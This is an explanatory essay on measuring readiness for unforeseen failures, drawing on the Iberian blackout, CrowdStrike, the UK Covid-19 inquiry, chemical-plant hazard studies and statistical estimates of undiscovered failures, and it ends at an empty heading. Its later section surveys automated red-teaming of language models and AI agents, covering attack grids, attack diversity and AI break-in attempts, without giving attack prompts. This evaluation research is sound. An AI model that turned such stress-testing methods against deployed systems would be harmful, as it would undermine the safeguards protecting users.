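# Measuring readiness for surprises nobody specified in advance

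## What does it mean to be ready for something nobody has named?

An unspecified surprise is a damaging event whose kind, cause or route was not on any list an organization used to prepare. Organizations mostly prepare from lists. A grid operator lists the power lines and power stations that could fail, a software company lists the faults its tests should catch, and each then checks itself against its list. Since the 1970s, researchers in political science, ecology, safety engineering and organization theory have asked what else an organization needs to cope with an event outside the list, and some have proposed ways to score this readiness in advance. Those scores are hard to check because the obvious method, waiting for a surprise and seeing who copes, takes years and requires a disaster to happen.

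The electricity grid of Spain and Portugal suffered such an event on 28 April 2025. Grid planners follow a rule called N-1, which requires the system to stay within its limits after the loss of any one element, such as a line or a generator. Planning checks had found no violations, according to Power Peak Digest's *Spain-Portugal blackout 2025* (2025), a trade account of the official factual report. At 12:32:57 a transformer near Granada disconnected, and less than half a minute later mainland Spain and Portugal had no power.

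Excessive voltage caused the collapse. Power plants can hold voltage down by absorbing reactive power (the part of the flow in an alternating-current grid that does no net work but moves voltage up or down). The plants behind the Granada transformer were doing this when a protective relay disconnected them for overvoltage. Without their absorption, voltage rose at other plants, relays disconnected those too, and each disconnection pushed voltage higher. Automatic systems then disconnected customers, as the defence plans prescribed. The *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, found that this could not stop an overvoltage collapse and called the blackout the first of its kind.

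The planning checks left out the thresholds of relays inside the power plants, though not through sloppiness. *The Iberian Blackout* (Albustami and Taha, 2025) explains that the standard calculation takes each single failure and works out only the power flows and transmission voltages once the system has settled. The Granada transformer tripped while the 400 kV network beside it was at 417.9 kV, well below Spain's limit of 435 kV. Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish grid operator, said that the day's events "far exceeded the N-1 safety criterion" and that its own calculations had assumed that generators obeyed the rules on voltage control. The operator has an interest in saying so, although ENTSO-E also found that some generators had diverged from the requirements.

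### Three kinds of surprise

Sometimes the hazard itself is missing from the list. Carpenter, Arrow and colleagues (2012), in *General Resilience to Cope with Extreme Events*, give the example of mad cow disease. Nobody foresaw that a change in cattle feed would produce a new illness. Checking for known cattle diseases would not have helped.

In other cases planners have listed the hazard but not the way it arrives. Japanese planners knew about tsunamis, but in 2011 a 14-metre wave went over seawalls built for a maximum of 5.7 metres. It shut down the backup generators of nuclear power stations, which planners had sited on the assumption that the walls would hold. The security company CrowdStrike knew that a bad update could do harm, and it ran its updates through a validator. On 19 July 2024 a bad update passed the validator and crashed Windows computers around the world. The validator checked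 21 fields of data while the program that read them expected 20, according to CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident Root Cause Analysis* (2024), and no test had put a specific value in the 21st. The Hacker News (2024) reported that earlier tests and updates had used a wildcard there, which accepts any value. Four earlier updates of the same type had run without trouble, and CrowdStrike listed that record among its reasons for trusting the next ones.

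Sometimes people inside the organization have already seen the problem. NASA staff knew that foam had struck the space shuttle *Columbia*, but their picture of the strike was imprecise, and managers did not think it showed a clear enough threat. The shuttle broke up on re-entry. In *Organizational resilience*, Vogus and Sutcliffe (2007) take this case from the safety researcher David Woods. They call an organization brittle when it treats the absence of failure as evidence of safety and leaves the burden of proof on whoever is worried. CrowdStrike fits that description fairly well in how it treated its four good updates.

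Hurricane Katrina falls just outside the subject because the hazard was known, and the failure was in not acting on it adequately. Boin, Comfort and Demchak (2010) describe it as a predicted disaster for which the authorities still could not prepare.

The Iberian blackout is mainly a case of an unlisted route, since the operators had plans for a collapsing grid but none that could deal with runaway voltage. It is also close to an unheeded warning, because many plants' protection settings had diverged from the rules or from what the system needed, and comparing the settings with the rules would have exposed some of this beforehand. Such cases are hard to sort partly because the answer depends on how detailed the list is. As entries narrow from "loss of the grid" to "overvoltage relay trips at a transformer near Granada", the share of events that count as surprises rises from almost none to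 almost all.

### Anticipation and resilience

The field's basic contrast, between anticipation and resilience, comes from the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky. He drew it in *Trial Without Error* (1979), a letter he wrote days after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Anticipation means finding evils and removing them before they occur. He defined resilience as "the capacity to respond to the unexpected by overcoming difficulties after they occur".

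In *Risk and Safety*, Wildavsky and Wildavsky write that anticipation works only if somebody knows what the harm will be, how probable it is, and what remedy would prevent it without making matters worse. Resilience requires much less prediction, but it needs a large stock of "generalizable resources", such as organizational capacity, knowledge, wealth, energy and communication, which people can apply to problems they did not foresee.

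Wildavsky argues for relying on resilience because the evils that might occur are endless compared with those that have occurred. Guarding against each one uses money that would otherwise pay for coping with the dangers nobody guarded against. The cost also drives out small organizations, leaving the response to a few large ones that are all likely to react in the same wrong way. In his view, a society that does this has fewer accidents, but the unexpected ones are more likely to be catastrophic. For energy policy, he concluded that a country should avoid depending on any single source.

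Wildavsky wanted a balance between resilience and anticipation. Relying on resilience alone would overload the capacity to respond, and some harms allow no second attempt. Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) accepted in *The Prophylactic Presidency* that a society in a precarious enough position has to anticipate the difficulties from which it could not recover. Wildavsky was also arguing against what he saw as overcautious regulation, but one can accept the distinction between anticipation and resilience without sharing his politics. A more awkward problem is that neither the letter nor the later article offers a way to tell whether an organization has enough generalizable resources, or the right ones.

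### Resilience to a named threat, and to anything

Ecologists and systems researchers make a related distinction between specified and general resilience. Specified resilience is the ability of a particular part of a system to withstand a particular threat. *Sensemaking as an approach for resilience assessment in an Essential Service Organization* (van der Merwe, Biggs and Preiser, 2019) gives the example of a bridge that has to survive a one-in-a-hundred-year flood. General resilience does not depend on which threat arrives. It is close to what Wildavsky, quoted by Vogus and Sutcliffe, called a capacity to act "without knowing in advance what one will be called to act upon".

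Carpenter and colleagues list nine conditions that support general resilience: diversity, modularity, openness, reserves, feedbacks, nestedness (small units of government inside larger ones, so that the response can match the size of the problem), monitoring, leadership and trust. They attach questions rather than numbers to these conditions, such as whether other parts of the system can do the job of a part that a shock has knocked out, which is a question about diversity. An assessor cannot simply add up nine scores, because some of the conditions conflict. Openness lets in both help and shocks, while modularity keeps shocks, and possibly ideas, from spreading. They wrote that how to balance openness and modularity in human systems was still a research frontier.

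Specified and general resilience can also conflict. Van der Merwe and colleagues write that focusing exclusively on one is likely to erode the other, and the Iberian blackout provides a small, clear example. In the half hour before it, operators used an agreed French-Spanish protocol to dampen oscillations in the grid. The protocol worked, but the same measures raised the voltage. It stayed within the permitted range, but that left less margin for the problem nobody had specified.

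Observing the mix of the two inside an organization is harder. When Eskom, the utility that generates about 95% of South Africa's electricity, rehearsed a national blackout, van der Merwe and colleagues collected short accounts from participants to see which resources they had drawn on. Staff used procedures and protocols but made little use of social networks and personal initiative, which belong to general resilience. It is hard to know how well this result describes Eskom, because a simulated emergency with a known scenario encourages people to follow procedures. They might behave differently in a blackout for which no procedure existed.

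### What a measure can probe beforehand

A readiness measure is a score or observation recorded before an event to show how well an organization would cope with it. It can apply to any of four stages: prevention (keeping the event from starting), detection (noticing it), response (limiting the damage) and recovery (getting back to normal work).

An organization can do well at one stage and badly at another. On 28 April, prevention failed despite the clean checks. Detection was partial because control rooms monitored transmission voltages, while the relays acted on voltages inside or behind the plants. The response was too slow where it could have helped. Shunt reactors, which absorb reactive power, were available, but at 12:32 only about 58% of Spain's reactor capacity was connected, and operators had to switch in the rest by hand. Recovery went much better. According to Power Peak Digest,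 Spain had eight islands of restarted generation by 15:30, and despite some failed first attempts, the Portuguese grid was back by 00:22 and the Spanish one by 04:00.

A single overall score for readiness would have hidden all of that. The most successful stage was also the one that depended least on the cause of the failure, which may matter. Restarting a grid after a blackout is much the same job whatever caused the blackout. This is one case, but it gives some reason to expect that general preparation is easier to measure for recovery than for prevention.

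### Scoring resilience after the event

To test a readiness measure, one needs a score for how the organization actually did. A common approach treats resilience as performance lost over time. Let π(t) be the organization's performance at time t (sales, say, or megawatts delivered) and π₀(t) the performance it would have had without the shock. Then

$$R = -\int_{t_{\text{pre}}}^{t_{\text{post}}} \left[\pi_0(t) - \pi(t)\right] dt$$

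R is the negative of the area between the two curves, from a moment before the shock to a moment after it. Zero means no net loss, a large negative number means a large net loss, and a positive number means a net gain. The area reflects how far and how fast performance fell, and how far and how fast it recovered. Researchers who use only one or two of these measures can reach opposite conclusions about the same firm.

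Nobody observes π₀, so an analyst has to estimate it, either by forecasting from the firm's own past or by using the average of similar firms that went through the same shock. Suppose two invented firms, Alder and Birch, each had quarterly sales of 100 before a recession. Alder's sales had been growing quickly, while Birch's had been flat.

| Sales after the shock | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
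| Alder, forecast | 110 | 120 | 130 | 140 | 500 |
| Alder, actual | 90 | 95 | 105 | 110 | 400 |
| Birch, forecast | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 400 |
| Birch, actual | 80 | 85 | 95 | 100 | 360 |
| Average of similar firms, actual | 85 | 90 | 95 | 100 | 370 |

Measured against each firm's own forecast, Alder scores 400 − 500 = −100 and Birch scores 360 − 400 = −40, so Birch is the more resilient firm. Measured against the average of similar firms, the same sales figures give Alder a score of 400 − 370 = +30 and Birch a score of 360 − 370 = −10, so Alder is the more resilient firm.

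Both choices are defensible, but the forecast depends on the assumption that Alder's growth would have continued, which is less certain over longer periods. The comparison with other firms depends on the assumption that the shock hit everyone equally hard, so a firm that was hit less hard will look resilient. The end date also matters, since a firm that does well for a year can fall behind over five. Results from a single shock cannot separate resilience from luck. Evidence of general resilience would have to come from following the same organizations through different kinds of shocks, for example by checking whether the firms that held up in the 2008 financial crisis also held up in the 2020 pandemic.

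### Which kind of validity counts

People may defend a measure on any of three grounds. It has face validity if it looks sensible to people who know the field. It has internal consistency if organizations that score high on one question tend to score high on the others. It has predictive validity to the degree that scores from before an event match what later happens.

The N-1 check has excellent face validity, but it gave no warning of the blackout. Internal consistency is no more reliable as a guide. Answers to questions about trust, leadership and openness could correlate strongly because every question picks up how content the staff are. A measure can have both properties and still be unrelated to how the organization behaves in a crisis, so predictive validity is the only one of the three that bears on whether readiness scores work. Vogus and Sutcliffe say readers should treat their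 own account of what makes organizations resilient as suggestive until somebody tests it directly.

Predictive validity is also the hardest to establish. Surprises are rare, so samples are small. An organization that gets a bad score may fix the problem, which makes a good measure look inaccurate. The analyst has to settle on a counterfactual before seeing the results, because otherwise they could choose afterwards whether a score that favoured Birch was right. The event also has to fall outside the list, because a score that predicts how a utility handles ordinary line failures may not predict how it handles a runaway voltage. For AI companies, the summer 2026 incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, was one chance to make the comparison.

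The candidate measures fall into six families. The first measures how much of the range of possible failures has been tested by red teams, the people or programs that attack or probe a system to find its failures. The second is a blind test, in which somebody secretly plants a fault to see whether the testers find it. The third consists of scales and questionnaires that resilience engineers use to rate how an organization monitors, responds and adapts. The fourth is exercises and drills, in which staff talk through an invented event or act it out. In the fifth, testers take away a building, a supplier or a computer system without saying why, to see whether work can go on. The sixth is a count of reserve capacity, meaning the staff, money, equipment or computing power that an organization leaves unused in normal times for use in abnormal ones.

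## How many real failures were on nobody's list?

One way to learn how often lists fail is to keep the list, wait for incidents, and count those that were missing from it. The result can be called the surprise rate:

$$\text{surprise rate} = \frac{\text{incidents absent from the list current when they happened}}{\text{all incidents}}$$

If 8 of a company's last 20 incidents were missing from its hazard register, its surprise rate is 40%. The register needs a date, because after an accident people easily persuade themselves that they had foreseen it. The closest counts come from chemical plants, where engineers have written hazard lists for decades, but no published study does exactly this calculation.

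### Chemical plants

The standard method is the hazard and operability study, or HAZOP. A team divides a plant's drawings into sections and goes through a fixed set of deviations for each section, such as too much pressure or no flow. For each deviation, the team asks what could cause it and what would follow from it.

Taylor, Hansen and colleagues (1982), in *Risk analysis of a distillation unit*, followed a Danish methanol recovery unit from design to its first runs. They did a HAZOP, analysed what would happen if an operator got each step of the procedure wrong, and went through a checklist built from about 2,000 past accidents. Together with a safety officer's checks, these methods identified about 200 significant hazards. Trial running in November 1980 revealed about 20 more that nobody could have found from the diagrams. If the trials exposed all the remaining hazards, which is a generous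 assumption, the work before the trials had found about 90% of the total (200 of 220). Taylor and colleagues wrote that only several years of operation would show how well the analysis had done.

Suokas and Pyy (1988), in *Evaluation of the validity of four hazard identification methods with event descriptions*, got a much lower figure by starting from things that had gone wrong. They collected 51 descriptions of accidents and disturbances at seven Finnish process plants, added 18 from a data bank, and judged which contributing factors four common methods would have identified. The methods would have identified 55% of the factors overall, with 66% for physical equipment, 49% for human actions, and 33% for management and information. Maintenance errors, design errors and operators' misreadings of the state of the process were the hardest to identify.

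These are percentages of contributing factors, so 45% is not the share of whole incidents that were surprises. They also depend on people who already knew what had happened judging what the methods would have found if applied, which probably makes the methods look better than they are. Still, 55% does not look like an outlier. Park, Pasman and Rogers (2018), in *Does a HAZOP reveal to us all the hazards*, write that studies done after an incident commonly find that analysts had identified only half of the important scenarios.

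Part of the gap between 90% and 55% may arise because engineers fix the hazards they list, so the incidents that still happen come disproportionately from hazards they missed. If a plant has 100 equally likely hazards and its engineers list and fix 90 of them, it will have a tenth of the accidents it would otherwise have had, but every one will be a surprise, so its surprise rate will be 100%. A surprise rate therefore means little without the number of incidents.

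The American evidence supports the same conclusion but is harder to express as a percentage. MacGregor's *Results Matter* summarizes an analysis of 21 major incidents between 1998 and 2008, which killed 39 people. Failure to identify credible causes during the hazard review contributed to more of these incidents than any other kind of failure. MacGregor also took the drawings from three finished HAZOPs and reviewed them with a rival method. At a heavy-oil facility, the HAZOP team had listed 58 distinct causes of trouble, while MacGregor listed 93 with the rival method. At a gas well, the counts were 67 and 119. MacGregor promotes the rival method, so the size of the gap is somewhat suspect. The HAZOP teams also listed causes that MacGregor's prepared sheets lacked, including forest fires and hailstorms. At the least, two careful reviews of the same drawings can produce quite different lists.

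The Process Improvement Institute, a consultancy that leads HAZOPs, claims that when a study is done well and covers startup, shutdown and maintenance as well as normal running, the report includes the accidents that later occur. The institute gives no count to support this, and it has an interest in defending the method. But it says accidents were missed usually because the client had not agreed to a HAZOP of non-routine operation, which fits the Finnish trouble with maintenance errors.

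### Why teams miss accidents

Baybutt (2003), in *On the ability of process hazard analysis to identify accidents*, gives ten reasons why a team might miss an accident. The team may have put the hazard outside the scope of the study, or never have heard of the failure mechanism. It may have discussed the accident and judged it not credible, which is more tempting at a plant that has run for years without trouble. It may also miss accidents whose causes lie in different sections of the plant, because it examines one section at a time. Only the last reason concerns phenomena that nobody had yet discovered. Baybutt does not estimate how often each reason applies, so we can't tell from the paper how many surprises a better team could have prevented.

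The mix may also have shifted since the Finnish study. In *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, Leveson (2026) argues that HAZOP and similar tools rest on assumptions about accident causes that are no longer complete now that plants depend so heavily on computers. She is proposing a replacement for them, but the best available numbers do describe plants of the 1980s.

Finding a hazard does not guarantee that anyone deals with it. During the trials of the Danish unit, engineers discovered that a single fault in the controller's output circuits could open the bottom valve of the distillation kettle at any time and release boiling methanol. Their records showed that they had found the same problem months earlier, so if the valve had opened in service, the accident would have counted as foreseen. The problem remained because the action sheet was ambiguous and the team had made only partial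 fixes.

### How finely to draw the list

As with the Iberian blackout, whether the problem at the Danish unit counts as a surprise depends on how detailed the list is. The analysts knew that a drum of hot residue might overfill, so they specified a weighing machine that would stop the flow at 100 kg. In the trials, residue still in the pipe took the pointer to 107 kg. The sensor reacted only as the pointer passed 100, so if an operator then pressed the fill button again, nothing would stop the flow.

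Suppose a plant has had 20 incidents, including an overfilled drum of this kind, and its engineers compare the incidents with three increasingly detailed lists.

| Typical entry on the list | Incidents covered | Surprise rate |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment failure or human error | 20 of 20 | 0% |
| Residue drum overfills | 12 of 20 | 40% |
| Operator presses the fill button again after the pointer passes 100 kg | 1 of 20 | 95% |

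The first list has a perfect score but is useless, and real organizations write lists like it. According to *Module 1 report* (Hallett, 2024), the first report of the UK's public inquiry into Covid-19, the Welsh Government's corporate risk register in 2019 used the term "disruption event" to cover every type of civil emergency. Andrew Goodall, later the Welsh Government's most senior official, told the inquiry that the risks in its registers had been "too generalised" and had probably given "some inappropriate assurance".

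A more useful rule is to count an incident as listed only if the entry led to a safeguard that works against that incident. By this rule the overfilled drum is a surprise, even though "residue drum overfills" was on the list, because the weighing machine did not stop it. The boiling methanol would be a failure to act, which is better counted separately. Applying the rule takes judgement, so somebody other than the owners of the list should settle the rule before looking at the incidents, and then apply it.

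An organization can also lower its surprise rate by listing every hazard it can think of. Taylor and colleagues guarded against this by also measuring discrimination, the share of listed hazards that turn out to be real, which was about 90% in their case. Long lists are also hard to use. Baybutt mentions a 46-page checklist that would exhaust any team that used it throughout a study.

### The pandemic the UK planned for

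In 2019 many people in the UK and abroad believed the country was among the best prepared in the world for a pandemic. Its national risk assessment that year contained two scenarios for human infectious disease. In the first, pandemic influenza would kill 820,000 people and make another 32.8 million ill. In the second, a new infectious disease other than influenza would kill 200 and make 2,000 ill. The health department had based the second scenario on the 2002–03 outbreak of SARS, which is caused by a coronavirus. In 2020 a new coronavirus, the type of virus behind the second scenario, spread on the scale of the first.

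The assumptions behind the two scenarios were more harmful than the numbers. The influenza scenario left out countermeasures because their effect would depend on the virus, so planners thought about coping with mass illness and hardly at all about preventing it. The small scenario assumed that basic contact tracing would control the outbreak. Nobody had considered a pandemic that needed contact tracing, and the UK had no system for testing, tracing and isolating people that it could expand to that scale.

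Little of the written preparation carried over to Covid-19. The government's only pandemic strategy was written in 2011 for influenza, and Hallett found that the government virtually abandoned it when Covid-19 arrived. Exercise Cygnus, the large rehearsal of 2016, had also used influenza. Successive risk assessments from 2008 to 2019 had stated that a national plan for SARS existed. The inquiry asked for this plan but never received it, and was not satisfied that it had ever existed.

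Hallett says the country avoided a worse outcome because of health and care workers, the scientists and companies that produced treatments and vaccines, and the council staff and volunteers who delivered food and medicine. But she says this in a tribute and does not measure how much each group contributed. These groups come close to what Wildavsky called generalizable resources. Some general resources were also short, since health and social care had been running close to or beyond capacity before the pandemic began.

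Officials had assumed that influenza could stand in for all pandemics. *Reducing unknown risk* (Lindhout, Kingston-Howlett and colleagues, 2020) describes the same habit in chemical companies, which pick the scenario with the largest impact to represent a whole group and so overlook the variety within it. Katharine Hammond, who ran the secretariat responsible for the UK assessment, defended the choice to the inquiry, saying that nobody can plan for everything, that the system relied on adapting its capabilities quickly, and that her staff lacked the capacity for several pandemic scenarios. Hallett disagreed and endorsed the Royal Academy of Engineering's recommendation to write a range of scenarios for each risk.

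Hammond has a point about cost, and more scenarios would not have been enough by themselves. A dozen pandemic scenarios would have left the same gap if they all assumed that nothing could slow the spread, but one that made officials ask how to stop an outbreak might have exposed it.

### Black swans and predictable surprises

Several witnesses and government departments told the inquiry that Covid-19 had been a black swan. Nassim Nicholas Taleb's *The Black Swan* (2007) made the term famous, using it to mean a rare event with extreme effects that lies outside normal expectations. It argues that such events shape history far more than the ones people plan for. *Predictable Surprises* (2004), by Max Bazerman and Michael Watkins, argues that many disasters surprise organizations whose leaders already had the information they needed to foresee them. Hallett's conclusion fits the second view.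 She found that after SARS and MERS, another coronavirus disease, a coronavirus outbreak on a pandemic scale was foreseeable and "not a black swan event".

The two claims are about different quantities, so both can be true of the same event. Taleb's claim is about the size of losses, so testing it means weighting the surprise rate by loss. Taylor and colleagues drew this distinction in 1982, when they defined completeness as the share of either the risk sources or the expected loss that an analysis identifies.

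In the invented plant, 8 of the 20 incidents were missing from the middle list. If 19 of the incidents cost £100,000 each and one of the unlisted ones cost £8.1 million, the total loss would be £10 million. The surprise rate would be 40% by count and 88% by loss (£8.8 million of the £10 million). Without the expensive incident, both rates would be 37%. Because one event can change the loss-weighted rate this much, even decades of one organization's records could hardly settle Taleb's claim. None of the studies of chemical plants weights its misses by loss.

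The test of Bazerman and Watkins's claim is whether somebody already knew enough about each unlisted event. The evidence tends to support the claim. Maintenance and design errors are familiar problems, and nine of Baybutt's ten reasons do not require a phenomenon new to science. In the UK case, Mark Walport, then the government's chief scientific adviser, warned about the gap that mattered. He wrote to the prime minister in October 2013 that the national risk assessment did not consistently drive decisions about prevention, and he repeated the point twice in 2014.

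Investigators look for warnings after a disaster, and if they have enough documents to search, they will usually find some. Nobody counts the equally reasonable warnings about things that never happened. If advisers send a hundred warnings for every one that comes true, it is fair to call the disaster "foreseeable", but that doesn't much help the minister reading the warnings. A proper test would collect the warnings first, then count how many later disasters they covered and how many warnings never came true.

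The data are fairly strong evidence against the idea that a careful list catches nearly everything, and they give some reason to doubt that most of the misses were unknowable. They do not show whether unlisted events cause most of the losses. Answering that would require dated lists from many organizations and the cost of every incident, but the Finnish study had 69 incidents and included no cost data.

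## Can the breadth of red-teaming show how much is left to find?

A company about to release a product cannot wait years for accidents to reveal what its hazard list missed, but it does have a record of what its red team has found. If the testers keep finding the same few failures, few others may remain, but if almost every failure they find is new, there are probably many more. Statisticians have ways of estimating from this pattern how much is left to find. Software engineers have been trying these methods since at least 2018, and researchers applied them to AI agents in 2026.

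### Scores for breadth

The crudest measure of breadth is the share of listed risks that the testers have reached. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) describes an automated red team and counts how many of six threat categories its attacks have triggered. One success in each category would give a perfect score.

Counting the filled cells in a grid is a more demanding measure of breadth. *Rainbow Teaming* (2024) sorted attack prompts by category of risk, such as criminal planning, and by style of attack, with a cell for each combination. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) explains that the program takes a prompt from the grid, generates a variant to suit another cell, and stores the variant there if it beats any prompt already in the cell. *Rainbow Teaming* acknowledged that its categories were fixed in advance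 and that the size of the grid limited the number of prompts. *RainbowPlus* (2025) removed the limit on prompts by storing many in each cell, but it still sorts them by risk category and attack style, so an attack in a style nobody has thought of would not fit any cell.

Other researchers measure how different the successful attacks are from each other. A program turns each prompt into a list of numbers, so that prompts with similar meanings get similar lists, and the score is the distance between the lists. Red-teamers can also reward an attacking model for producing attacks that are far from its earlier ones. *DiveR-CT* (2024) reported that existing rewards of this kind encourage variety at first but work less well as training goes on. OpenAI's *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024) instead got variety by generating many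 different goals, each with its own test of success, and then training the attacker to reach them. Distance is a slightly odd measure of breadth, because prompts about unrelated subjects may exploit the same weakness and nearly identical prompts may exploit different ones.

More recent work counts results as well as prompts. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming* also reports how many distinct, confirmed failures its system finds per unit of time, how far they are from known attacks, and how often they can be triggered again. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) compared language models over 400 automated break-in attempts. In 100 runs, GPT-4o-mini took 98 different paths and fully succeeded 56% of the time. Gemini Flash-Lite fully succeeded 85% of the time, but its attacks were narrower. It never reused the login details it had stolen, so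 it could miss attacks that go from one service to another.

Red-teaming can score high on any of these measures and still leave many failures undiscovered. Testers can learn about those by plotting the number of kinds of failure found against the number of tests run. The curve rises steeply at first and then flattens, and its slope at any point is the chance that the next test will reveal a new kind of failure.

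### Estimating what nobody has seen

Suppose a red team runs 1,000 sessions with an AI agent and finds 60 kinds of failure, never more than one per session. It saw 20 of the kinds once, 10 of them twice, and the rest more often. The Good–Turing estimator, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, gives the chance that the next session will show a new kind:

$$\hat U = \frac{f_1}{n} = \frac{20}{1000} = 2\%$$

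Here n is the number of sessions and f₁ is the number of kinds of failure seen exactly once. This works because each session can be compared with the other 999. A session would have surprised someone who had seen only the others if its failure appeared in none of them, which is true of 20 sessions in 1,000.

If kind i turns up in a share pᵢ of sessions, the expected value of f₁/n is Σpᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹, and the expected chance of an unseen kind in the next session is Σpᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ. These are nearly equal when n is large, and the estimate f₁/n is slightly too high on average. It is an upper bound only in that average sense, and in a single sample it can be too low. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, simulated a product with 20 equally common bugs. After 25 reports the estimate averaged 29.3% and the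 true figure 27.7%, but the estimate was at least as high as the true figure in only 53% of the samples.

The statistician Anne Chao found a way to estimate the number of kinds. Let λᵢ be the number of times the team should expect to see kind i in its sessions. For rare failures, the chances of seeing it zero times, once and twice are about e^(−λᵢ), λᵢe^(−λᵢ) and λᵢ²e^(−λᵢ)/2. A standard inequality (Cauchy–Schwarz) then gives

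$$\Big(\sum_i \lambda_i e^{-\lambda_i}\Big)^2 \le \Big(\sum_i e^{-\lambda_i}\Big)\Big(\sum_i \lambda_i^2 e^{-\lambda_i}\Big)$$

The left side is the square of the expected number of kinds seen once. On the right are the expected number never seen, f₀, and twice the expected number seen twice, f₂. So f₀ is at least f₁²/(2f₂), and the red team should expect at least

$$60 + \frac{20^2}{2 \times 10} = 80 \text{ kinds}$$

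This count of unseen kinds is only a lower bound, because a million more kinds that each occur once in a trillion sessions would leave the record unchanged. In the example, at least 20 unseen kinds have a combined 2% chance of occurring in a given session, so their average frequency is at most one in 1,000 sessions.

Two teams can use a simpler method called capture–recapture, which ecologists use to count animals by tagging some and seeing how many tagged ones turn up in a second catch. Suppose one team finds 40 kinds of failure and another, working independently, finds 30, with 12 in common. The second team found 12 of the first team's 40, or 30%. If it also found 30% of all kinds, the total is 30 / 0.3 = 100. Together the teams have found 58 kinds, so about 42 remain.

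### When the tests find nothing

If the testers find no failures, the Good–Turing estimate is zero, which is too optimistic. A better approach is to find the highest failure rate at which a clean result would still be plausible. With a failure rate of p, the chance of 3,000 independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when p is about 0.001, so 3,000 clean trials still allow a rate of nearly 1 in 1,000 at 95% confidence. In general, the upper bound after n clean trials is about 3/n, known as the rule of three.

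Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, uses the same arithmetic to work out how much a clean result shows. If a model gives harmful answers 1% of the time, 299 prompts will reveal at least one with 95% probability, so a clean result on a few hundred prompts is good evidence against a rate that high. But on a benchmark of 520 prompts, a model that does harm once in 1,000 prompts is 77% as likely to get a clean result as one that does harm half as often, so the result hardly helps to tell them apart. Kaur examined eight sets of tests and concluded that they were adequate for common harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

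Skilled attackers can provide much more evidence than a fixed list of prompts. Suppose a campaign would break an unsafe model 90% of the time and an acceptable one 10% of the time. By Kaur's calculation, one failed campaign then provides as much evidence as about 4,400 clean prompts from a passive benchmark aimed at a 1-in-1,000 harm. But if the campaign would break 90% of both, its failure provides no evidence. A red team's success rate therefore means little until someone has measured how often the team succeeds against models known to be flawed and models known to be sound. One way to measure this is to plant flaws in models deliberately.

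There is a limit to what any amount of testing can show. In 1993 the software-reliability researchers Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini considered systems such as aircraft controls, for which a common target is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. By the rule of three, showing this with 95% confidence takes three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. They also asked what a clean record is worth by itself. If nobody knew anything about the failure rate beforehand, a program that has run for t hours without failing has a probability of about

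$$\frac{t}{t+x}$$

of running for another x hours without failing. For another t hours, that is 50%. The same formula applies to sessions with an AI system. A million clean sessions would give only about a 0.1% chance that the next billion are clean too.

Littlewood and Strigini concluded that confidence beyond this has to come from something other than the tests, such as a simple design or a mathematical proof. People can disagree about how much prior knowledge to put into the formula, and a company that understood its system well could justify a better figure. But it is hard to see how anyone could have that kind of knowledge about a failure nobody has described.

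### The record in software fuzzing

The best evidence on these estimates comes from fuzzing, in which a program feeds software many generated inputs to try to make it crash. Marcel Böhme's *STADS* (2018) treated fuzzing like an ecological survey, with each path through the software as a species and each input as an animal caught. The number of paths that only one or two inputs have taken is used to estimate how many paths no input has taken. If there have been no crashes, the estimated chance that the next input takes a new path also serves as an upper bound on the chance that it causes a crash.

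Böhme fuzzed six widely used programs, running each ten times for 100 hours. In four of them, the estimated total number of paths came within 10% of its final value in the first 12 hours. That final value was itself the estimate at 100 hours, so this mostly shows that the estimates settled, and they did not always settle on the right number. After 48 hours with libxml2, which reads XML files, the fuzzer had found an average of 6,672 paths, an estimated 67% of the total, which implies a total of roughly 9,900. When the same runs reached 800 hours, they had found an average of 10,846.

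Liyanage, Böhme and colleagues (2023), in *Reachable Coverage*, tested seven such estimators more thoroughly. They began with five small programs that the fuzzer could explore completely, so they knew the right answer. After an initial period, six of the seven estimators came within 15% of it. On six real programs, all seven tended to predict "false peaks", apparent limits with more coverage still to be reached beyond them.

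| Program | Highest and lowest estimates of reachable blocks of code, after one day | Blocks actually reached after one week |
|---|---|---|
| ffmpeg | 15,362 to 17,237 | 22,555 |
| freetype2 | 6,439 to 7,068 | 7,204 |
| gif2png | 486 | 506 |
| jasper | 4,004 to 4,517 | 4,584 |
| jsoncpp | 1,113 | 1,124 |
| readelf | 2,782 to 3,105 | 3,056 |

For five of the six programs, a week of fuzzing reached more code than the highest estimate. The estimates were too low even for gif2png and jsoncpp, where all seven estimators agreed exactly. The errors for those two programs were small, about 4% and 1%, but for ffmpeg the fuzzer reached 31% more code than the highest estimate.

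Some underestimation is expected, because Chao's estimator and its relatives are lower bounds. Another cause is that modern fuzzers learn. When an input opens up a new part of the program, the fuzzer makes more inputs like it, which changes the odds of reaching everything else. One run on the image library libjpeg-turbo jumped from about 2,000 paths to 2,500 after some 65 hours, with little sign of it in the earlier data. According to *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (2025), later research found that existing methods significantly underestimate the risk of undiscovered bugs when a fuzzer learns in this way. A human red team also learns from its successes, so estimates based on its findings are probably too low as well.

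Breadth does not reliably show even which tester is better. Böhme (2022), in *On the Reliability of Coverage-Based Fuzzer Benchmarking*, ran ten fuzzers on 24 programs for 23 hours and found a very strong correlation between how much code a fuzzer covered and how many bugs it found. But the ranking of fuzzers by coverage did not agree strongly with the ranking by bugs found, so the fuzzer that covers the most code may not find the most bugs.

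### Forecasts for AI systems

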